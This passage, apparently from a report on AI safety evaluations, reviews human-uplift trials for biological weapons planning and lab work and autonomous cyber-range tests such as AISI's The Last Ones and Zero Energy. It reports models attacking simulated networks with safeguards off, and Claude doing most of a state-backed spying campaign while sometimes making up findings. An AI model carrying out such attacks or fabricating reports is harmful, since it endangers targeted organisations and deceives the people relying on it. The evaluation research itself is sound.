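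The 10% rule can miss large relative increases when success is unlikely. The technical experts gave biological plans written from scratch with the model an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon. Even if the plans from the search-engine sessions had no chance, the gain would be only seven percentage points, too small to count as material on that measure. A rise from 1% to 7% would also be too small, though it would make an attack seven times as likely to succeed. Better scores for a single stage could have triggered the rule, but the absence of material uplift in biology doesn't rule out an important change in the overall chance of success.

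A table caption in the paper appears to give the wrong threshold for reliability, which Gupta and colleagues measured by the graders' estimates of success for the whole plan. The caption gives 70%, but no domain came near that, and the table marks the radiological estimate of 23% as exceeding the threshold. In the main text, 70% is the threshold for a different measure, the share of plans for which the model gave scientific or technical instructions. That share was between 96% and 97.8% in every domain. The reliability thresholds come from records of past plots and differ by domain; the threshold for radiological delivery is 7%.

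After the trial, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the kinds of help it had given, concentrating on the radiological domain, and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues say the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested with the same criteria. They give no scores or number of participants for the retest, so outsiders cannot judge how large the improvement was. The changes may have made the model less willing to help while leaving the underlying knowledge in place.

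### What a grade for a plan can show

A fair trial can show that people write better plans with access to a model, and which stages improve. It can also reveal an early mistake that would make all the later work useless. But a good plan doesn't show that the participant could carry it out, and a participant who had a model write most of it may not even understand it. Mouton and colleagues expected carrying out an attack to be more complicated than planning one, and Anthropic lists tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence among the things its trials left out.

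This doesn't always make the measured uplift too high. A planning trial stops when participants hand in their plans, so the grade also leaves out any later help with troubleshooting. So neither a good plan nor one with a critical failure proves whether its author would succeed.

The difference between two groups' grades is usually more trustworthy than the grades themselves. If an expert gives a plan a 28% chance of success, nobody knows whether that is roughly right, because nobody will ever try the plan. The comparison can still be fair if the same experts are equally generous to both groups. But they might be more generous to the group that used a model, because models write fluent, well-organised text, which a grader could mistake for technical quality even without knowing that a model was used.

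### When an existing model is the baseline

Most planning trials compare a model with the internet. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) instead compares the company's first open-weight model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Ten people used each model, all without scientific training or study beyond undergraduate level. They had five hours to plan the laboratory production of a dangerous virus and could use only the model they were given.

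Nemesys Insights, which also worked on Amazon's trial, helped develop the rubric. Fourteen pass-or-fail indicators, weighted by importance, made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the required sequence before it failed.

Participants using Kimi K3 scored 6.6 on average and those using Beam scored 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI saw slight evidence that Beam was safer but acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant.

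The company also concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this, because no group worked without a model. It also had too few people to detect help that benefits only some novices. If one novice in ten could write a good plan with Beam, about 35% of groups of ten would include nobody who could. The participants also had less training than Amazon's minimum for a biology participant, so most might have scored zero with any current model.

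Nine of Beam's ten users scored zero on the planning task, but not because the model lacked knowledge. Beam scored 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions about practical laboratory work. That was the highest score of the 13 models Reflection AI tested, and 31% is enough to beat the typical expert. The model may have refused to help, or its users may not have known what to ask.

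Comparing a model with the internet helps a developer find out whether the model is dangerous. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 measures marginal risk, meaning how much releasing Beam would add to what people can already get. This comparison is particularly reasonable for open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw Kimi K3 now that its weights are public. If Beam gives an attacker no more help than Kimi K3 does, withholding Beam would do little to protect anyone.

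But this baseline moves with every release. If each new model helped novices 10% more than the one before, each step might look too small to matter, yet ten releases would multiply the help by about 2.6. Developers who compare their models only with one another could all find little marginal risk while the total risk kept growing. Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds avoid this problem by fixing the baseline at the tools available in a particular year.

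A new model can also add risk without being more capable if it is cheaper to run or easier to modify. Reflection AI says Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computing power of many similar models to answer a request. Beam also refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests in a separate test, more than almost every other model. If refusals explain its low score in the planning trial, users who removed its safeguards might get much more help than the trial suggests.

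A trial can answer both questions by including three groups: one with only the internet, one with an existing model and one with the new model. Anthropic's virology trial of Mythos Preview had this structure, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the existing model. Reflection AI could have done the same by adding a group without a model, though groups of ten would still have been too small. If one person in ten succeeded with the existing model and three in ten with the new one, the new model might have tripled the success rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

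## Laboratory trials with harmless substitute tasks

A laboratory trial tests the physical work that a planning trial leaves out. Participants spend days or weeks at a bench, and researchers measure what they make, so the result depends less on experts' opinions. For safety, participants work on a substitute task, which usually covers part of the production stage and little else.

### Choosing a substitute task

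In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) suggest five criteria for a substitute task, based on a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. First, the task should be safe enough that no likely mistake creates a hazard. This rules out harmless ingredients that become dangerous when mixed, even if the task never calls for mixing them. The task should also be hard enough that few people in the control group can finish it, because a model can't add much if most people succeed without it. It should resemble work that the assumed attacker would do, with equipment that attacker could get. It should have separate parts, so that people who fail at one can still attempt the next. Finally, researchers should judge success by measurement rather than an observer's impression.

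These criteria can conflict. The safest task may be the least like the dangerous one, and testing parts of the work separately leaves out the difficulty of combining them. If almost nobody can finish a task, an improvement is hard to detect unless the trial is very large.

In the Los Alamos trial, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to put a gene into harmless bacteria and get them to make a protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The work took three days, and everyone could make two attempts. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed all three days. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without it had done so. But tests found the protein in samples from only three people with the model and two without it, so the groups differed by one person under the study's own definition of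 success. Even if all five people with the model had made the protein, the difference between the groups would not have been statistically significant.

An expert helped anyone who got stuck, which let Romero-Severson and colleagues watch people attempt more of the task. But a lone attacker wouldn't have this help, and giving it to both groups may have hidden a difference between them. The most useful findings came from watching people work. During preparations for the trial, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model didn't seem to have this problem, but reading its long answers slowed people down.

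Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that laboratory trials should focus on describing how a model changes people's work instead of testing for statistical significance. That is sensible when each group has only five people. But a developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also needs to know whether a difference could be due to chance, and observation alone can't show that.

### The Active Site trial

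Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest published laboratory trial, which Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These were the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers.

To count as novices, participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100. The participants were therefore probably more able and more familiar with biology than a typical member of the public.

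Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Hong and colleagues gave them a goal for each task but no instructions. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. They couldn't ask other people for help or study the tasks outside the sessions. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models before learning which group they were in.

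Three of the five tasks were a core sequence that stood in for making a virus from its genetic code. In these, participants had to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and produce a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. The other two tasks were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and an extension in measuring RNA.

For safety, no task used the product of an earlier one. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Even someone who completed all five tasks had therefore not carried out a whole project. The virus was simpler to make than some that cause disease, so the success rates don't show how often novices would succeed with a dangerous one.

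| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

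The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Five people did this with only the internet and four with models, so the trial detected no uplift. All the intervals in the table include 1, the value for no effect.

Cell culture gave the best evidence that the models helped. People with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference (p = 0.025).

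That second result is weaker than it looks. Excluding people who missed sessions can make randomly assigned groups less comparable, although 64 people remained in each. Hong and colleagues also tested only for improvement and did not correct for comparing several tasks, because they considered each task a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks after the warm-up would have required a p-value below 0.0125.

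### Why help with single tasks did not carry through

People with models completed the sequence of three core tasks slightly less often than people without them. Multiplying the ratios for the individual tasks gives about 1.6, which seems to suggest the opposite, but this calculation is misleading because the same person had to succeed at all three tasks.

The percentages correspond to 53 people with models and 42 in the internet group who succeeded at cell culture, but that advantage didn't help anyone with cloning. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed the sequence. In the internet group, 14 people succeeded at cloning, nine produced the virus, and five did both. In the group with models, 12 succeeded at cloning and 14 produced the virus, but only four did both.

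If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, only about two people in each group would have managed both. The actual numbers were higher, probably because a few unusually able or determined people succeeded at both tasks. With the models' help, some less able people may have produced the virus but then failed at the cloning.

Luck could explain the result just as well. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can change the outcome when so few succeed. If one success had moved from the internet group to the group with models, the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 1.23. The trial can't show whether the models' help was lost at a difficult task or whether chance hid a small overall benefit.

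### How many people a trial would need

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence with the internet and 40.4% with models. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of a significant result. Outside forecasters had also expected more people to succeed. Because so few people in the internet group succeeded, Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

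A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the significance test is, and z₂ depends on the power. For a 5% test that looks for a difference in either direction, with 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take:

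n = 7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.0044 ≈ 320

A trial would therefore need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. They tested only for improvement, which reduces the requirement to about 250 per group. The number also depends on the baseline success rate. Detecting a doubling from 20% would take about 80 people per group, while detecting a doubling from 1% would take about 2,300. A very difficult task leaves room for uplift but may require a trial too large to be practical.

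Five people in the internet group completed the sequence. The result would have been significant only if at least 13 of the 77 people with models had completed it, which is more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. A real doubling of the completion rate could therefore easily have gone undetected.

The trial was much better at ruling out a large absolute increase. The difference in completion rates was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to 6.9. In Righetti's risk model, described earlier, an AI model passes the laboratory test if an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates can complete the work within three months. A ten-point increase lies outside the interval, which is evidence that the models of mid-2025 would not have passed, although the trial lasted eight weeks and its participants were mostly students. Righetti is also one of the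 trial's senior authors.

### What intermediate steps and pooling can recover

A small trial can provide more information if it records how far each person got. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, with starting the task as the first step of each. A larger share of the group with models than of the group without them reached 21 of the steps, all except the last step of cloning. Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17 steps, which matches the total for the three core tasks alone.

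The results for those 21 steps depend on one another, because anyone who completes a late step has normally passed the earlier ones. An AI model that only encouraged more people to start could therefore put its group ahead at every later step. To account for this, Hong and colleagues also used a statistical model based on the furthest step each person reached. It gave probabilities of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that access to the AI models had helped.

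Progress through the steps matters to an evaluator if it makes eventual success more likely. Someone who has almost finished after eight weeks might succeed in the ninth, and an attacker could have longer than eight weeks. But people can also move quickly through the easy steps and all get stuck at the same hard one. In the cloning task, people with models made their first request for materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group.

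Choosing the intermediate steps is also difficult. Hong and colleagues registered a milestone for each task before the trial. In the virus production task, ten people with models reached the milestone but 14 met the criterion for success, so at least four succeeded without reaching it. The researchers had lowered the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure because they had supplied too little starting material for the higher target. They made this change after the trial but before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have made it to favour either group.

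Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in one model. It allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's skill, but assumed that the effects of AI on the tasks were related, so results from the other tasks could inform the estimate for a task with few successes. The model estimated that access to AI would make a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It gave an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive.

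This estimate is more precise than the result for most single tasks, but it measures something different. The pooled data include measuring liquids, which most people could do without a model, and measuring RNA, which wasn't part of the core sequence. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance. Their conclusion that an average effect above 2.6 times is unlikely depends on the five tasks being reasonably representative of others.

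An evaluator also cannot apply the 1.42 to each of the three core tasks and multiply. That would predict a 2.9-fold increase in the number of people completing the sequence. The estimate from the same pooled analysis was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. There was little sign that the models helped with cloning, and skill was correlated across the tasks.

### A much larger effect on computer tasks

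*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the Scale AI study mentioned earlier, used many of the same models but found far more uplift on tasks that required no physical work. It tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

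Ten of the participants had backgrounds outside science. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and programming experience, and most of them did a single longer task, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

Experts using the internet also answered four of the question sets, and novices with models outscored them on three. But Zhang and colleagues gave the experts only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Some participants had also tested language models or written instructions for them before. The result shows how well novices could do with these models given enough time, but it does not show that they had become better biologists than the experts.

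The models often did better alone than novices did with them. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, experts scored 22%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The gap between the novices and the models is partly because the novices used models from 2025. But Zhang and colleagues also concluded from their own comparisons that participants weren't getting the best available answers from the models.

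*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the two studies the most rigorous attempts yet to replace theory about this risk with evidence. It describes both as randomised trials, but that term fits Hong and colleagues' study better because the ten participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tests switched between conditions in a fixed order.

The figures of 4.16 and 1.42 also aren't directly comparable. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 55% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even perfect help could have raised the success rate by a factor of at most about 1.8. A difficult written test leaves more room for a large ratio. But this ceiling doesn't explain the result for the core sequence, where only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded.

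More importantly, a novice can copy a model's correct answer into a written test, but in a laboratory has to act on it, notice when something has gone wrong, and try again. Safeguards probably don't explain the gap, because Hong and colleagues had switched off the safety classifiers, and 89.6% of Zhang and colleagues' participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

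### Why the models did not help more in the laboratory

Tacit knowledge is the most familiar explanation. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if people learn laboratory techniques better by watching them. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who used the models lost confidence in them, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

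But the results for single tasks don't fit this explanation very well. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and recognising healthy cells by eye. More than half the internet group managed it anyway, and it showed the clearest sign that the models helped. The models seemed to help least with cloning, where participants had to identify the right pieces of DNA from their sequences. Much of that work depends on accurate information, which a language model should be able to provide.

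The participants' conversations with the models suggest that the models often gave them wrong information. Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

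In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND published a separate analysis of those conversations, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It reports that the models often gave incorrect advice and concludes that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In its example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right.

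Wrong advice convincingly explains why participants in the cloning task made requests faster but didn't request the right materials more often. It explains the other results less convincingly. A transcript can show that advice was wrong, but not whether the participant would have succeeded with better advice, or whether they made a mistake at the bench that they never noticed or mentioned.

Participants may also have used the models poorly. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph could show a model what a novice might struggle to describe. Bean and colleagues' medical study and Zhang and colleagues' finding that models often did better without their users both support this possibility.

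If poor use were the main problem, heavier users might be expected to do better. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture. But people choose how often to ask for help, and those who are struggling may ask more. The estimated odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard increase in use, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 2.73 was too wide to rule out a benefit. A fairer test would randomly assign some people to receive much more training with the models.

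These explanations can all be true at once. A beginner might ask a vague question, receive a wrong answer, and be unable to tell from the failed experiment whether they or the AI had made the mistake. The evidence best supports wrong advice as the main problem in cloning, but it doesn't show how much each problem contributed to the overall result.

### What newer models and trained users might change

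Newer models could make a considerable difference if wrong advice was the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the accuracy of the models' advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. If better advice had enabled all 14 people in the model group who produced the virus to succeed at cloning too, about 18% of the group would have completed the core sequence. That is nearly three times the internet group's rate, and the difference would have been statistically significant. This is an extreme case, because some of those people would probably still have made mistakes at the bench.

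If the main obstacle was physical skill or the way people used the models, better advice alone would make less difference, and clearer demonstrations, more practice or tools that monitor people as they work might matter more. Hong and colleagues also mention models designed for biology, which can reduce errors in analysing sequences and preparing experiments. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that current systems could do.

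No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison suggests a new trial might have a different result, but more accurate advice may not lead more people to complete the work. Repeating the trial with the same tasks and newer models would be more informative. It should include a new internet group, because the new recruits might do better or worse than the original ones, and it would need several hundred people to detect a doubling of the completion rate.

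No published controlled laboratory trial has measured how much models help trained biologists. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can ask more precise questions and recognise incorrect answers, which may explain why demonstrations with trained researchers have looked more promising. But a demonstration without a control group doesn't measure uplift. Experts might also gain less on routine tasks because they already know how to do them.

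Trials with experts are harder to design because the difference in skill between a recent graduate and someone with 20 years of practice may be larger than the difference a model makes to either. Researchers could instead compare each expert with themselves by assigning two similar tasks, one with the model and one without it, and having half the participants use the model first. The two tasks would have to be equally difficult, and lessons from the first might still help with the second. Active Site lists doctoral students among the groups that future trials could study. Until someone runs a trial with experts, developers must judge thresholds for expert teams without controlled evidence of what those teams can do in a laboratory.

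## Computer tests that run the whole sequence

Laboratory trials have to use harmless substitutes for part of the pathway, but testers can run most of a cyberattack as it would happen in practice. They build a network that nobody depends on, let a model attack it, and reset it afterwards. Because the model carries out the attack, testers don't have to guess whether a written plan would have succeeded.

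### How a cyber range works

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. It moved from questions in a chat window to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and find hidden data. According to Ghanem (2025) in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute then started building cyber ranges because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic and didn't represent defenders' monitoring well.

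On a range, a model works towards its goal by entering a command, reading the result, and deciding what to do next. A run ends when the model reaches the goal or uses up its budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The testers do several runs because the same model can succeed on one and fail on the next.

The compute budget can change the result considerably. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, two of them in cybersecurity. Larger budgets substantially improved the cyber scores, and newer models usually made better use of them. A test with one small budget can therefore hide much of the progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets, which shows what attackers could achieve with little money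 or with ample resources.

Even runs at the high end are fairly cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that made less progress. An attacker with $1,000, the most in Zhang's lowest funding tier, could pay for 11 runs at the higher price.

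Testers also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. AISI reports how many runs succeeded. OpenAI counts a scenario on its own ranges as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials, and GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios under that rule. A model with a 5% chance of success on each trial would pass a scenario 56% of the time. The rule is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying, but it gives the same score to a model that succeeds once and one that succeeds every time.

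### Results on The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's name for the 32-step range mentioned earlier. The simulated company network has about 20 machines, and its builders planted a chain of weaknesses that leads from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens.

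| Model | Source | Runs completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI, April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | AISI, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | AISI, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, April 2026 | 1 of 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |

AISI doesn't explain why its figure for GPT-5.5 is higher than the one in OpenAI's card. Before the release, OpenAI gave AISI two versions of the model, one similar to the launch version and one that refused fewer cyber requests. AISI may have used a different version for its May results or made new attempts with the same one. The gap could also be due to chance, since two sets of ten runs with the same underlying success rate would differ by at least this much more than half the time (p = 0.58).

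Chance could also explain the rise from three completions to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview (p = 0.37). But the newer version also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the office part of the network before reaching the equipment. AISI concludes that its estimates can change noticeably between versions of the same model, so a developer can't assume that test results from an early version still hold at release.

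The Last Ones is now almost too easy to test the best models. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole attack in AISI's July results. A range that the best models nearly always finish can show that a weaker model is catching up, but it can't show how much more the best models could do.

### What the average number of steps hides

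Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over its first ten runs, and three of those runs reached all 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. That is only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16. Mythos Preview's overall average was a little over a third higher than Opus 4.6's, but the more important difference is that it sometimes took over the whole network, which Opus 4.6 never did.

A model needs to be very reliable at each step to finish a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally difficult and a single failure ended the run, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 30% of its runs, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step, which a test of individual steps could easily miss, would double the number of successful attacks.

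The real steps probably aren't equally difficult. If they were, a model that finished 30% of its runs would average about 12 steps in its unfinished runs, well short of Mythos Preview's 18. A few hard steps later in the chain, or the token limit, may have stopped most of Mythos Preview's unfinished runs, but seven runs are too few to be sure.

Step counts are still useful when no model finishes, because they distinguish a model that got halfway from one that never started. But they don't explain why a run stopped. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell from such a record whether a model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. A human expert might quickly get a model past one missing step, while a model that loses track of its plan would need constant supervision.

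The security company Irregular has also compared single tasks with whole operations. In its tests for OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 succeeded 98% of the time on tasks that simulated network attacks and 92% of the time on finding and exploiting software flaws. It succeeded only 26% of the time on 11 long scenarios, though it solved seven of them at least once. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in the right order or to recover from their own mistakes. Failures like these would make single-task tests overestimate what a model can do by itself, although Irregular concludes from them that such tests underestimate the risk.

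### A harder range with no planted route

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger protections and no deliberately planted route. The institute spent five months building it and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On December 1, 2026, it reported that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an unrelated technical fault didn't interrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly completed The Last Ones, failed every time.

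Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. But the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to attribute to chance. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Unlike the maps of biological attacks described earlier, a range without a planted route is not limited to the routes its makers have thought of. Zero Energy's builders gave the models a goal and let them find their own route. Completion is a natural score here because there is no planned list of steps to count.

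Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a set-up error let the models reach internal systems earlier than AISI had intended, so the test doesn't show that they could have got in from outside. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and one of the network's usual security features wasn't running. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and used no cloud services. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

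In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had found that the same model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the two organisations used different targets. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to hardened targets, so a developer and an outside tester could agree about what a model did but disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

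### What a range leaves out

Even The Last Ones covers only the middle of the pathway. It begins after someone has gained access to the network and ends when the model controls it, before an attacker has stolen anything or demanded a ransom. Real operations can also take an expert much longer than 20 hours. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* says they can take weeks or months.

A completion rate therefore can't serve as the overall chance of success in a risk model like Murray and colleagues'. Suppose a model takes over a network in 60% of runs once it is inside. If an attacker had a 10% chance of getting in and a 30% chance of finishing before anyone intervened, the overall chance of success would be only 1.8%. (The last two figures are invented.)

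The Last Ones also has no active defenders, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access. Zero Energy has automated protection, but no person or AI system responds to what it detects.

Evasion is also the skill that has improved least in Irregular's single-task tests. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 54% of evasion attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol on 51% and GPT-6 Astra on 52%. Over the same period, the success rate for finding and exploiting flaws reached 100%. Models may therefore be improving fastest at the parts of an attack that ranges measure, and a test with defenders might show much less progress.

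In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) say that useful assessments will probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model might appear to improve only because it faced weaker defenders. Testers could reduce this problem by testing an older and a newer model against the same defenders, without telling them which one they were facing.

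Not all of the omissions make ranges easier than reality. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks by themselves. An attacker with no particular target can look for a poorly defended company.

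### A model alone or a person with a model

All these range results come from models acting alone, so they don't measure uplift directly. AISI said that a person guiding the models on Zero Energy might improve the results, but it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

When a model acts alone, its success comes close to measuring the uplift it would give a novice. Someone who knows almost nothing about attacking networks would almost never succeed without help, so if the model can do the work, nearly all the success comes from the model. A model that does the work itself also depends much less on its user's understanding than one that only gives advice. Bean and colleagues found that people often failed to use a model's correct medical advice. The novice would still have to set up the tools, find a target, gain access and deal with the safeguards that AISI had switched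 off.

For an expert, the score is a poorer guide. An expert who could already complete the attack might use the model to save time and attack more organisations. In the risk formula, this would raise the number of attempts more than the chance that each one succeeds. Irregular judged that GPT-5.5 gives significant uplift to novice and moderately skilled attackers and can even help highly skilled ones. OpenAI's card doesn't describe a controlled comparison that measures this uplift. Sperisen and colleagues compared AI agents with humans, which shows which performs better but not how much an agent would help a person.

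In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions during each operation. Claude sometimes exaggerated or made up findings, so the attackers had to check its results.

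The campaign shows that attackers can use a model against real organisations, which no range can establish. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because a state-backed group might have broken into the same organisations without AI. A model could do 90% of the work without raising the chance of success at all. Anthropic's account covers only a campaign the company detected, so it doesn't show how often similar attempts fail or succeed unnoticed.

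### In biology, only the computer work can be run

Automated tests in biology can cover work such as designing proteins, as the DRYLAB-Bench study did. Lee and colleagues tested how well seven models could find and operate specialised software.

The models first had to choose suitable tools. When a question described what a tool needed to do, many models scored around 80%. All seven did worse when the question described a biological project and they had to work out which tool it required. Refusals explain only part of the drop, since models that answered almost everything also did noticeably worse. This resembles the gap Irregular found between single cyber tasks and long scenarios, though here the models were still only answering questions.

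Lee and colleagues then had the models operate two tools, one for prediction and one for protein design. The models could often use them, but most were not perfectly consistent, and their success depended on the protein. Closed-weight models frequently refused, or a content filter stopped them. A low score could therefore reflect either a lack of ability or working safeguards, and someone might get further with an open-weight model than with a more capable closed-weight one.

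Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may help non-experts use these tools and that more targeted tests of their design abilities are worthwhile. That is a fair reading, but no non-experts took part, so the study doesn't measure uplift. It also covers only the first steps of one stage, leaving the laboratory work, production and dissemination untested.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) recommends testing AI agents and biological tools together, because together they may be able to do things that neither can do alone. The Forum is an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. It also says developers need to monitor agents differently from chatbots, because signs of misuse may be spread across a series of software commands and data requests.

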